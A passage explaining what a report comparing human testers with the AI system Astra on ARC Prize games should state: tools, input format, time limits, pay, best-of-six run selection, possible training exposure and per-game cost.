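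ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

### Conditions to report

A report that compares people with an AI system should state which tools each side had and in what form each received the task. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems had identical information, but the people looked at a coloured screen, while the models in its standard tests received each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the results. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one game with the frames in the usual text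 format. But the Duke harness used in that test also let the model process its record of the game with Python code, which may have made the grids much easier to read.

Researchers should also report time limits. The testers had to start wrapping up each game after about 20 minutes and stop at 30. Most failures had little to do with these limits, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. People seem to have given up, so the failures are weak evidence of what they could have done with more patience.

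Payment may have influenced that patience. Testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. A tester who was stuck could reasonably move on to an easier game, and the foundation excluded some who rushed through the games with little effort. It paid no bonus for using few actions, although the score depends on the number of actions. Pressing a key to see what happens takes almost no effort, so people may have explored more freely than if every action had cost them money. This could explain some of Astra's advantage in actions.

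A comparison of attempts should count the AI system's runs as well as the people's attempts. Each person had one attempt at a game, though they could restart a level. The AI system's score of 99.9% was the best of six runs at different settings. Choosing the best run made little difference on that harness, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it made a large difference on the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

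Practice is harder to document. Testers saw each game only once but played about nine in a session, so by the last one they had some experience with games of this kind. An AI system may have trained on the public games or on imitations of them. The foundation tried to limit this advantage by giving the private games different rules, but it can't inspect the training data of the models it tests.

The report should also give the cost on both sides. The 99.9% run covered 55 games at about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, plus the $5 for a success. If testers solved the private games as often as the public ones, that would be about $35 per solved game, or roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. That figure should be compared with the cost of the electricity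 the model used, because the price of running Astra also covers chips, buildings and staff.
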